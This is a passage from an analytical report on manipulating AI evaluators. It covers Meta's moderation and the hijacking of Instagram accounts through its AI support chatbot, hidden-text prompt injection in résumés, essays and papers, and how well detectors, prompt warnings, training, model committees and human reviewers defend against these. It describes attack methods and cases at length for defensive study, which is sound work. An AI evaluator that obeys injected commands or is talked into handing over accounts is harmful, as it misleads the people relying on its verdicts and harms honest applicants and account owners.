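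In Brazil, President Lula's re-election campaign accused Meta of limiting his reach and favouring his opponent. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. The country's electoral court ordered equal treatment under threat of a daily fine of about $98,000. Wallace reports that the 17 measures Meta then listed for the court included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' ad accounts. Meta can evidently provide fast human review when the stakes are high enough, but offering it to everyone would be difficult.

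Less famous users can wait for months. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes Fran Soza Martínez, a Berlin journalist who lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment rental service because Meta had disabled the Facebook account linked to them. When he followed the link to appeal, he got a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, though he hadn't submitted any. Linked accounts would make a false fail more valuable to an attacker, since one removal could take down several projects.

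PRAZZLE Arts, a platform for artists run from Hamburg, lost its Instagram page and the work of thousands of people on it, according to its founder, Ann Austin. Festivals began to question whether the organisation was stable. Austin paid for Meta's verified subscriptions to get human support, but spoke to a person only once and got no help. Meta permanently disabled the account after a few months.

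Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether it guarantees that a person oversees the review of an appeal, and got no answer. Meta states on its policy page that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and EU law doesn't let platforms decide complaints by automated means alone. But a person could still make that final decision after only a nominal review.

The independent board that Meta funds to review its decisions has also raised concerns about due process. WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* reports that the board wants Meta to tell users which rule they broke and whether automated systems played a role. Two women in the story lost their accounts over alleged child exploitation, which they denied. They got their accounts back after the station contacted Meta.

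Without that information, a user can't distinguish an ordinary error from a campaign of false reports, and independent reviewers often can't either. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms outside court, says that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content it needs to review the decision.

It is very hard for outsiders to estimate how often coordinated false reporting succeeds against automated moderation, even with data on successful appeals. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This shows that wrongful decisions are common in absolute terms, but the figure doesn't separate manipulation from ordinary mistakes,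 and it excludes everyone who gave up on appealing.

### When the target is the support desk

Account recovery is also an evaluation step. When someone claims to own a locked account, the system must decide whether to let them in, and if it wrongly accepts the claim, it gives the account to a stranger.

In 2026, outsiders exploited High Touch Support, an AI-assisted recovery system for Instagram, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people as affected in its entry for Meta. Meta's letter calls the accounts "potentially" compromised, so the attackers may not have taken over all of them.

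According to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, hackers persuaded the support chatbot to link email addresses they controlled to other people's accounts, then reset the passwords. The attacks coincided with the hacking of several prominent accounts, including the Obama White House's.

According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*, Meta says the AI tool worked as intended and blames a bug in a separate part of the code for the failure to verify the email address properly. If so, this was mainly an ordinary software failure and should not be counted as 20,225 successful manipulations of a model's judgement. It is still a confirmed case of people misusing an automated support tool to get a decision they had no right to. A careful human agent might have asked why the owner of the Obama White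 House account was using an unfamiliar email address.

The case also shows why the rule for acting on an AI's verdict needs its own checks. A chatbot can be misled by a false story without doing much harm if it cannot send a reset link to an unverified address.

### Does AI adapt faster than the people trying to fool it?

Meta thinks changing tactics are a reason to use more AI. In its March announcement, it said technology is better suited than people to some work, including policing drug sales and scams, where offenders constantly try new methods. It said the newer systems can adapt to slang and code words and cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before.

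This argument has some merit, since one update to a model covers every post at once. A model can also combine signals that a person would probably dismiss. In one of Meta's examples, someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each action looked harmless by itself, but the AI detected a takeover. Meta also says its tests found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

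These results show that AI can find things people miss, which is different from showing that it adapts faster. Before a platform can respond to a new trick, it has to notice the trick. Suppose drug sellers invent a code word. If human moderators understand it after two days but their employer needs three weeks to train everyone, the word works for 23 days. If an automated system takes ten days to notice and one day to update, it works for only 11, and Meta's argument holds. If the system doesn't notice for two months, a quick update hardly matters. (All these numbers are invented.)

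Misuse of the recovery tool went unnoticed for more than six weeks, from 17 April until Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to Gizmodo. The flaw was in account security, so the delay may not be typical of content moderation, where users can report what they see.

Changing the model can also disrupt attackers. The Decoder reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Tricks that worked on Gemini may fail on Muse Spark, but others may start to work.

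Meta's models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online. As AI takes over more of the reviewing, people will make fewer new decisions for the models to learn from, and the old decisions can't include code words invented since. Meta can pay experts to label new examples, but someone first has to find the posts that the AI evaluator wrongly considered harmless.

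## How well do technical defences work?

Technical defences can act at several stages of an evaluation. Software can check the file before a model reads it, and the operator can specify in the prompt which text the model should distrust. Developers can train a model to ignore embedded commands, and an operator can ask several models for verdicts. All of these defences miss some manipulations. Several also change the verdicts on honest work, which matters a great deal when nearly all submissions are honest.

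### Comparing the page with the extracted text

One defence against hidden text is to check for differences between the page and the extracted text, without judging whether the words are suspicious. Zhang and colleagues built two such checks for their résumé study.

Two methods look for hidden text in résumés. The cheaper one checks for suspicious formatting, such as tiny type or text in nearly the same colour as its background. About 2% of résumés contain such formatting, and a language model reads only those excerpts to decide whether someone hid them on purpose. The other method has a model compare an image of every page with the text extracted from it.

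| | Formatting check | Image comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Precision | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Cost of about 200,000 résumés | $20 | $2,680 |

Precision is the share of flagged files that contain a manipulation. Decorative text and leftover watermarks caused false alarms in the formatting check, and the image comparison sometimes flagged visible text as hidden. The researchers reviewed by hand 100 résumés that both checks had flagged, and all of them contained a manipulation. An operator could run the cheap check on every résumé and the expensive one only on those it flags. This would cost under $3 for 10,000 résumés but would miss about a quarter of the manipulated résumés that the cheap check finds.

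Recall, the share of manipulated files that a check finds, is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues read 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither check had flagged and found no hidden injections. Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or some 1,800 missed résumés, compared with the estimated 720 that the two checks found together.

Only 62,029 of the 83,277 résumés in this dataset got a valid result from both methods, mostly because the image comparison timed out on long documents. An operator has to decide what happens to files that don't get a complete check, and letting them through unchecked would be a mistake.

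False alarms can be very rare on well-formatted documents. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that reads the displayed page with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images into text, and looks for suspicious phrases that are in the file but not visible on the page. The tool raised three false alarms on the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a rate of 0.09%. Two came from text with letters outside the English alphabet, so false alarms could be rare overall but still fall mostly on certain groups of authors.

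The operator can also remove anything a person can't see. *ResumeShield* (2026) tests a system that does this to every résumé before scoring. The system caught every kind of concealed text in the paper's own benchmark and took less than half a millisecond per document, though those documents averaged only 462 characters. Removal is also fairer than rejection, because an applicant whose template came with stray hidden text isn't penalised and nobody has to guess at their intentions.

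None of this helps against visible text. *ResumeShield* detected only half of the visible injections, and a student whose essay no teacher will read has no reason to hide one. Visible lies and padding also get through. Checks limited to text can't detect manipulated images either. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) manipulated the figures in research papers. Their subtlest changes raised the sum of eight review scores, each out of 10, by up to 14.11 points, but required access to a model's internal workings that most authors don't have. Conversely, a detector that relies only on OCR can miss text hidden inside the file (*CrackedPDFs*, 2026).

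### Detectors that read the text

Other detectors read the extracted text and look for passages that resemble an injection. Zhang and colleagues tried three of them on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden injections. That 1% is close to the real rate. The number of files a detector flags follows from its recall and precision:

$$\text{flagged} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{manipulated files}}{\text{precision}}$$

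A detector called DataSentinel had a recall of 87% and a precision of 0.9%. For every 100 files it should have flagged, it therefore flagged about 9,700 files in total ($0.87 \times 100 / 0.009$).

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Manipulated files found | Honest files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87% | 0.9% | 87 | about 9,600 |
| PromptArmor | 7% | 58.3% | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5% | 45.5% | 5 | 6 |

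DataSentinel did worse than chance. It flagged 9,700 files but caught fewer manipulated ones than the roughly 97 expected from picking that many files at random. PromptArmor flagged few honest applicants but missed 93 of the 100 manipulated files.

PromptArmor's result is less damning than it looks, because it searches for commands. If these files had the same mix as the rest of the résumés in the study, only about ten contained a command, and PromptArmor may have found most of those. The others contained lists of skills and similar material, which would be unremarkable in any résumé. A detector that sees only the words can't know that the applicant hid them. The visibility checks can, which is why they suit this problem better. (The test doesn't show how much higher their recall is, because the researchers chose the 100 files from those that both checks had already flagged.)

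Even a good detector is less precise when manipulation is rare. PIGuard, the best detector in the Michigan State grading study by Li, Filippov and colleagues, had a precision of 99.6% against handwritten instructions, in a test where about half the answers contained an injection. Together with its recall of 93.9%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 0.4% of honest answers. If only 100 of 10,000 answers were manipulated, it would flag 94 of those and about 37 honest ones. Its precision would then be 72%, so a teacher who automatically failed every flagged student would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

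Detectors also work best on familiar kinds of attack. PIGuard found 94% of the handwritten instructions and 88% of those refined by a language model, but only 78% of the long series of invented grading examples, and about half of these series on one of the four sets of questions. A second detector, OSS-Guard, found 96% of the handwritten instructions but only 3% of the invented examples, which contain no command for it to recognise.

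Long papers are also harder to check, because a single injected sentence is easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues divide the paper into chunks and compare each one with a database of known attacks. They report no false positives, but their attack library had only 12 variants of injected instruction, and such a database is a weak defence against attacks unlike those it contains.

A perplexity filter blocks text that is too improbable according to a language model. When Li, Xu and colleagues tested one on machine translations, it reduced the attack success rate from about 60% to 28%, but accepted only 43% of honest translations. Asking a language model to spot attacks left about the same success rate and accepted 67% of the honest ones. Neither method would be accurate enough for an exam. Perplexity filters are also unlikely to catch the commands in real résumés, because those commands are ordinary,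 readable sentences.

*Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) reports that asking an AI reviewer to look for injected text substantially reduced the success of attacks, but that attackers who adapted to this check could partly get around it.

### Telling the model what to distrust

A warning in the prompt is the easiest defence to add. The operator puts markers around the submission, tells the model to treat everything between them as data, and may repeat the real task at the end.

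The results conflict. Marking off the résumé and stating who could change the rules worked very well in the best cases that Roy and colleagues tested. Li, Xu and colleagues tested markers, a repeated task and a warning separately, and none of them reduced attack success. The studies used different prompts, models and tasks, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

The Michigan State results are in between. The table gives the share of answers whose score still rose when the prompt included a warning, and the share when PIGuard checked the answers instead.

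| Grader | Handwritten instruction: warning | Handwritten instruction: PIGuard | Invented examples: warning | Invented examples: PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

With warnings, every grader except Claude still averaged above 30% across the three kinds of injected text. PIGuard did far better, but these figures slightly overstate its performance because Li, Filippov and colleagues assumed that every flagged answer would get the score it had before the manipulation. In practice, someone has to remove the injected text and grade the answer again.

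Warnings changed honest students' scores by less than 1% of the scale. Where a warning is placed may matter. One test measured a small model's attention to an injected instruction, meaning the internal weight the model gave to that part of its input. A warning placed before the student's answer reduced this attention by 54.5%, while warnings placed after the answer reduced it by 28% and 32%. This makes sense if a model must be told that a text is untrusted before it processes the text, but attention in one small model is only indirect evidence about scores.

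The rest of the prompt also matters. Li, Xu and colleagues changed a judging prompt one component at a time and kept the changes that made it harder to manipulate. One attack made the model Mistral-7B choose a bad translation over a good one 96% of the time with a widely used prompt, but only 14% of the time with the improved one. A different attack still succeeded 38% of the time, so careful wording is useful but can't be the only protection.

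### Training a model to ignore commands

Some defences aim to train the model to distinguish instructions from data. Mu and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary examples of a model following instructions and inserted an unrelated instruction into the data of each. They then trained a model to point out the inserted instruction without following it. The examples were not about hiring, so an operator could use the method without collecting manipulated résumés.

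They compared this training with a one-sentence instruction in the prompt to reject anyone trying to cheat. The first four rows below show how often hidden text improved a candidate's rating. The last row shows how many candidates without hidden text the model accepted as at least a potential match.

| | No defence | Prompt rule | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
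| Invented experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Hidden keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| False claim that the job requirements have changed | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |
| Honest candidates accepted | 46.2% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 26.8% |

The prompt rule didn't help against false claims about the job requirements, perhaps because such claims don't look like cheating by the candidate. Training did help against them, but it helped least against hidden keywords, which aren't instructions. Applicants mostly hide keywords and similar material, so a defence built to recognise inserted instructions targets the less common problem.

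The rise in false rejections, shown in the last row, is the most worrying result. The prompt rule raised the rate by 12.5 percentage points, training by 10.4 and the combination by 19.4. With both defences, the model rejected about two in five of the honest candidates it would otherwise have accepted.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and ten of them hide text in their résumés. The combined defence reduced attack success by 26.3 percentage points on average, so it would prevent two or three undeserved ratings. It would also reject about 190 honest applicants whom the undefended model would have accepted. A "false rejection" here means a change from the undefended model's verdict, so some of these applicants may have been poor matches whom that model had accepted too easily. Even so, an employer would probably be better off without this defence if only 1% of applicants were manipulating. The balance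 would be much more favourable if half of them were.

### Extracting fixed fields before scoring

An operator can also use software to copy a few facts from the submission, such as qualifications and years of experience, into fixed fields, and show the evaluator only those fields. A field that accepts only a number between 0 and 50 cannot contain a command.

The limits on what each field accepts provide most of the protection. Mu and colleagues placed hidden text in several parts of a candidate's profile, and for most models it was especially effective in fields such as the name, current position or location. A "current position" field that accepts any text is therefore still open to injection. The researchers recommend strictly separating the job requirements from the candidate's data, removing invisible text, and keeping both the original and the cleaned file for later checks. They didn't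 test the effect of these measures separately.

Recording facts in fixed fields doesn't verify them. An applicant who invents ten years of experience still gets a 10 in the experience field. The evaluator also loses any information that doesn't fit a field. This hardly matters for a driving licence, but almost nothing in an essay fits, so the method is of little use to a school marking essays.

### Asking several evaluators

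A committee of different models is harder to fool than a single model. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) found that committees reduced attack success rates by 20 to 47 percentage points, and recommended them for high-stakes evaluation despite the extra cost.

How much a committee helps depends on how often a trick that works on one model also works on the next. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports transfer rates of 50.5% to 62.6% between openly available models. Suppose that a submitter has a trick that works on one member of a committee of three, and that it has an independent 60% chance of working on each of the other two. A majority vote needs only one of them to agree, so the trick succeeds with probability

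$$1 - 0.4^2 = 84\%$$

If all three models have to accept, the chance falls to $0.6^2 = 36\%$. Requiring agreement is clearly the better defence.

Requiring several models to agree is also hard on honest submitters. Mu and colleagues gave three models the same 463 pairs of jobs and candidates, without any manipulation. One model accepted 80.3% of the candidates, another 46.2% and the third 19.9%. If all three had to accept a candidate, at most 19.9% could pass. The models gave the same rating (no match, potential match or strong match) in only 20.7% of cases.

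Disagreement between models is therefore a poor sign of manipulation. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests checking whether several models' verdicts agree, because filters that look for commands miss manipulated content. The idea is sound in principle, but the three résumé models disagreed about whether to accept the candidate in 69.5% of ordinary cases, so an operator who investigated every disagreement would have to review most cases. Part of the problem is the task, since three people with hiring experience also disagreed on 59% of the pairs they read. Comparing models' verdicts should work better where careful judges normally agree, for example on whether a mathematical answer is correct.

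Comparing submissions with each other gives some extra protection. Li, Xu and colleagues found that a manipulated answer came first less often as the number of competing answers grew from two to ten, although any answer is less likely to come first among ten than among two. Ranking isn't safe by itself either. In the experiment by Baxi and colleagues, weaker applicants overtook stronger ones.

### How to test an evaluator

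Published results may not apply to another evaluator, so an operator has to test the complete system, including the text-extraction software, with the same settings that will be used for real submissions.

The basic method is to grade each submission with and without a manipulation and compare the two scores. Because the work is otherwise identical, differences in quality between submitters don't affect the comparison. Scores can still vary by chance, so Li, Filippov and colleagues graded every answer five times and averaged the scores. The operator should also grade some unchanged submissions twice to see how many scores rise without any manipulation.

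The success rate needs the score gain beside it, and the number of decisions that changed. An invented example for an essay grader with a 100-point scale shows why:

| Change to the essay | Scores that rose | Average gain | Changed from fail to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, graded again | 30% | 0 points | 2% |
| Attack the defence was built for | 33% | 0.5 points | 3% |
| Attack the defence was not built for | 60% | 12 points | 25% |

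Nearly all of the 33% in the second row is noise. The third row shows a real weakness that a test limited to familiar attacks would have missed.

Some manipulations also improve the work a little. A student who has a model polish an essay may fix real mistakes, and deserves credit for that part if the rules allow the help. Li, Xu and colleagues subtract it with a separate measure of quality:

$$\text{gain from manipulation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(s'_i - s_i) - (q'_i - q_i)\big]$$

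Here $s_i$ and $s'_i$ are the evaluator's scores before and after the change, and $q_i$ and $q'_i$ are the quality scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1. If polishing raises the evaluator's score by 0.20 and quality by 0.05, the evaluator has over-rewarded the polishing by 0.15. The result depends on how accurate the quality measure is, so for essays it is worth having people grade a sample without knowing which versions are the originals.

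Honest submissions belong in the test as controls, with the defence switched on and off. The operator should count how many the defence blocks and how many verdicts it changes, since Mu and colleagues' defences did their damage through lower ratings. The sample should include the kinds of file that caused false alarms elsewhere, such as decorative templates, very long documents and names with unusual letters. It also has to be large, because a false alarm rate of one in a thousand is invisible in a sample of 100 but would affect ten honest people in a pool of 10,000. (How many live cases people should check is a separate calculation.)

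Finally, the operator should withhold some classes of attack from whoever builds the defence and use them only for testing. PIGuard and OSS-Guard performed almost equally well against handwritten instructions and differed clearly only on less familiar attacks. A stricter test gives attackers a description of the defence and time to adapt. Li, Xu and colleagues did not do this in their comparison, so their figures may be too optimistic for a defence that submitters know about. The operator needs to repeat the whole test whenever the model, the prompt or the amount of step-by-step reasoning changes, including when a supplier updates the model without being asked.

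## Do human reviewers catch what the AI evaluator misses?

Some manipulated submissions get past every technical defence, and operators often count on a person to catch them. But reviewers are prone to automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a recruiter interviews an applicant because of an inflated score. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, as when a moderator scrolls past a coded drug advert.

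### Why people agree with the machine

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. The review found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot else to think about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Hiring software creates the same problem if it lets reviewers accept a ranking with one click but requires a written reason to change it.

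According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. A teacher who already knows that the AI gave an essay 26 out of 27 may read it looking for its strengths.

Rare errors are harder to catch because people stop expecting them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley showing that vigilance fades when a person's job is only to monitor. In the hireEZ study, about one résumé in 1,400 contained a hidden command. A recruiter who reads 20 résumés a day would come across one roughly every 70 working days.

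Finally, reviewers may put themselves at risk by disagreeing with the AI, while agreeing is usually safe. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to project how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. The advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

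### Screening résumés with a biased AI

The most direct evidence on hiring comes from *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. Four applicants were qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. For the qualified applicants, the researchers used only work histories that other people had rated similarly beforehand.

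The first round had no AI recommendations. In later rounds, the recommendations were neutral, moderately biased (at rates taken from real language models) or completely one-sided. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified applicants had to favour one racial group, so the researchers could measure which one. These are the estimates from their statistical model for the higher-status jobs:

| AI recommendations | White applicants' share of the AI's recommendations | Chance that a participant chose mostly White applicants |
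|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. They resisted a little when the recommendations were completely one-sided, but about nine in ten still followed them. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards the applicants the AI favoured. The participants weren't professional recruiters, but those with hiring experience didn't do noticeably better.

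The AI in this experiment never recommended the unqualified applicant, and the four qualified ones were about equally good. Following its advice was therefore an easy way to break a tie and never meant interviewing a worse applicant. The experiment doesn't show that people would interview a bad applicant on the AI's advice, which limits what we can conclude from it about manipulation.

Participants chose the obviously wrong applicant, whom nobody had recommended, in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%). Picking three résumés at random would include him 60% of the time, so most people were clearly reading. The researchers dropped those 345 rounds from the analysis, so the 90% in the table comes only from rounds in which people passed this attention check.

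### Do people and AI judge better together?

It makes sense to follow an AI that is usually right, so whether a reviewer improves the result depends on how well the person and the AI would each do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and both together.

The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. If individual scores typically spread by 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

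The average covers two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI at a task, the combination was better than either (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same interface, and an AI with the same accuracy, for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
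| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

This is encouraging for injected commands, since a teacher who reads the essay will grade it much better than an unprotected AI grader that obeys a command to give full marks. The hotel reviews are less encouraging, because they were written to deceive and people alone judged them correctly only 55% of the time. A human reviewer may therefore do little to stop well-written lies about past jobs.

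Later work mostly supports the main finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears when only the experiments from 2022 and 2023 are counted, which could have meant that newer systems work better with people. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated follow-up by the same group, again finds that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, from 171 comparisons) and better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955). Results vary greatly between experiments in both analyses, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

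Some arithmetic shows how a careful reviewer can still do damage. Let $e$ be the share of AI verdicts that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects, and $s$ the share of right verdicts that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

$$e\,d > (1-e)\,s$$

Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of the AI's wrong verdicts and wrongly overturns 5% of its right ones. If the AI is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 8 verdicts and wrongly overturns about 50. If it is wrong in 100, the reviewer corrects 80 and wrongly overturns 45. The reviewer corrects more verdicts than they wrongly overturn only when the AI's error rate is above about 6%. A reviewer whose only task is to find a rare manipulation should therefore be reluctant to overrule verdicts for any other reason.

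### 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

The best-documented case of human review in name only comes from the health insurer Cigna, though it involves neither manipulation nor a language model. In March 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported on Cigna's PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") system, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for that test or treatment. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.

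According to former employees, these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former employee said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Internal records showed that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. The doctors received a monthly scorecard of how many claims they had cleared.

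Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer finally read his medical record and decided in his favour, seven months after the test.

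Cigna rejects this account and calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a denial. That would be more than a signature, but Cigna doesn't mention the patient's medical record, the kind of record that settled van Terheyden's case.

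Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Under the health plans, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this condition because they were the ones using the algorithm. In his ruling, Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, because the patients hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. At this stage a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

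The case has moved slowly since. By August 2026, two of the original named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The stipulation also refers to a parallel lawsuit in Connecticut. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The court has scheduled the trial for the end of November 2027, more than four years after the first complaint.

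### What the reviewer can't see

Cigna's doctors could presumably have found many wrong denials by opening the files. Opening a manipulated submission may not reveal the manipulation, because hidden text doesn't appear on the displayed page.

Hidden text does no harm if the reviewer judges the page independently, since a hidden command can't influence someone who never reads it. The trouble starts when the reviewer also sees the AI's verdict. An ordinary résumé with a score of 95 ought to look odd, but a recruiter in a hurry may assume that the AI noticed something they missed. (The ICML reviewers whom Agarwal and colleagues caught had the hidden instruction in their own copy of the paper.)

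A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary is less able to catch manipulation, because the submitter may have shaped that summary. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) found that a manipulated model could write a plausible recommendation for the weakest of three applicants, but did not test whether recruiters would believe it.

| What the reviewer reads | Hidden command | Hidden list of skills | Invented job in plain view |
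|---|---|---|---|
| AI's summary only | Invisible, and may have shaped the summary | Looks like real skills | Looks like a real job |
| Displayed page only | Invisible, but can't sway the reviewer | Invisible, but can't sway the reviewer | Visible, may be believed |
| Extracted text only | Visible | Visible, but looks like real skills | Visible, may be believed |
| Page and extracted text together | Visible, and clearly hidden | Visible, and clearly hidden | Visible, may be believed |

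No way of displaying the file exposes an invented job. That takes a question at the interview or a call to the previous employer.

### Can a required reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human reviewers can do harm. He cites evidence that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. If they can't, requiring human oversight makes people less worried about the risk without removing it. Agencies can then adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have had to reject, and avoid responsibility for the resulting harm. Green says oversight would be a reasonable compromise if any of the proposed forms worked.

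The University of Washington researchers similarly write in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that policies calling for humans in the loop fall short, because their participants couldn't adequately spot and correct the AI's bias. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that she doesn't want to put all the responsibility on the people who use AI, since the scientists who build it know the risks.

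Human reviewers can catch what the AI evaluator misses, but not in every case. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together outperformed either alone where people were the better judges, as they are when a manipulation has fooled the AI. Whether the review makes use of that better judgment depends on how it is organised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* accepts that approving every case turns into rubber-stamping when volumes are high, but treats this as a problem of organisation. It proposes that people approve individual decisions only when these exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and monitor exceptions or overall results elsewhere.

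Some reasons to involve a person also have little to do with accuracy. Wilson and colleagues cite work by Binns on some of them, including a person's ability to take account of local circumstances, answer for the decision and give reasons that others can challenge. A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a case does none of this, so these reasons support human review only when the reviewer actually considers the case.

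The Cigna case supports both sides. The doctors' signatures made mass denials look like medical judgements for years, much as Green would predict. But the two patient claims that survived in court both rely on requirements that a doctor decide. One relies on the health plans' promise that a medical director would decide. The other, under California's unfair competition law, relies on a state statute that, according to the plaintiffs, requires licensed physicians to decide what is medically necessary. Requiring human review therefore seems worthwhile if someone can check whether the review happens, but Green's objection applies fully if nobody can.

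### Designs that improve review

The best-supported change is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. There is evidence that this reduces over-reliance on the AI, and *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is well known to give better results than either alone. The paired graders in Estonia's school exam already work separately.

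Independent judgement also helps to expose manipulation. If a teacher gives an essay 12 points and the AI gives it 26, the gap is a reason to look at the file. A gap of four or five points would mean little, because GPT-4.1 and human graders ordinarily differed by that much on the Estonian twelfth-grade essays. However, the reviewer has to read the whole submission, so the AI saves almost no time on that case.

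Explanations from the AI are a poor substitute for checking its work. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task. The AI evaluator could therefore cite the line that earned each mark. If it cites "five years of Python" on page two and the reviewer sees only an empty margin there, the reviewer has found hidden text.

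Hidden text shows up in the text extracted from a document but not on the visible page, so showing reviewers both should help them find it, though experiments with reviewers are lacking. Software should highlight the differences, because few people will compare two copies of a résumé line by line. Reviewers also need to know what a difference may mean, or they may accuse innocent authors, as happened at NeurIPS.

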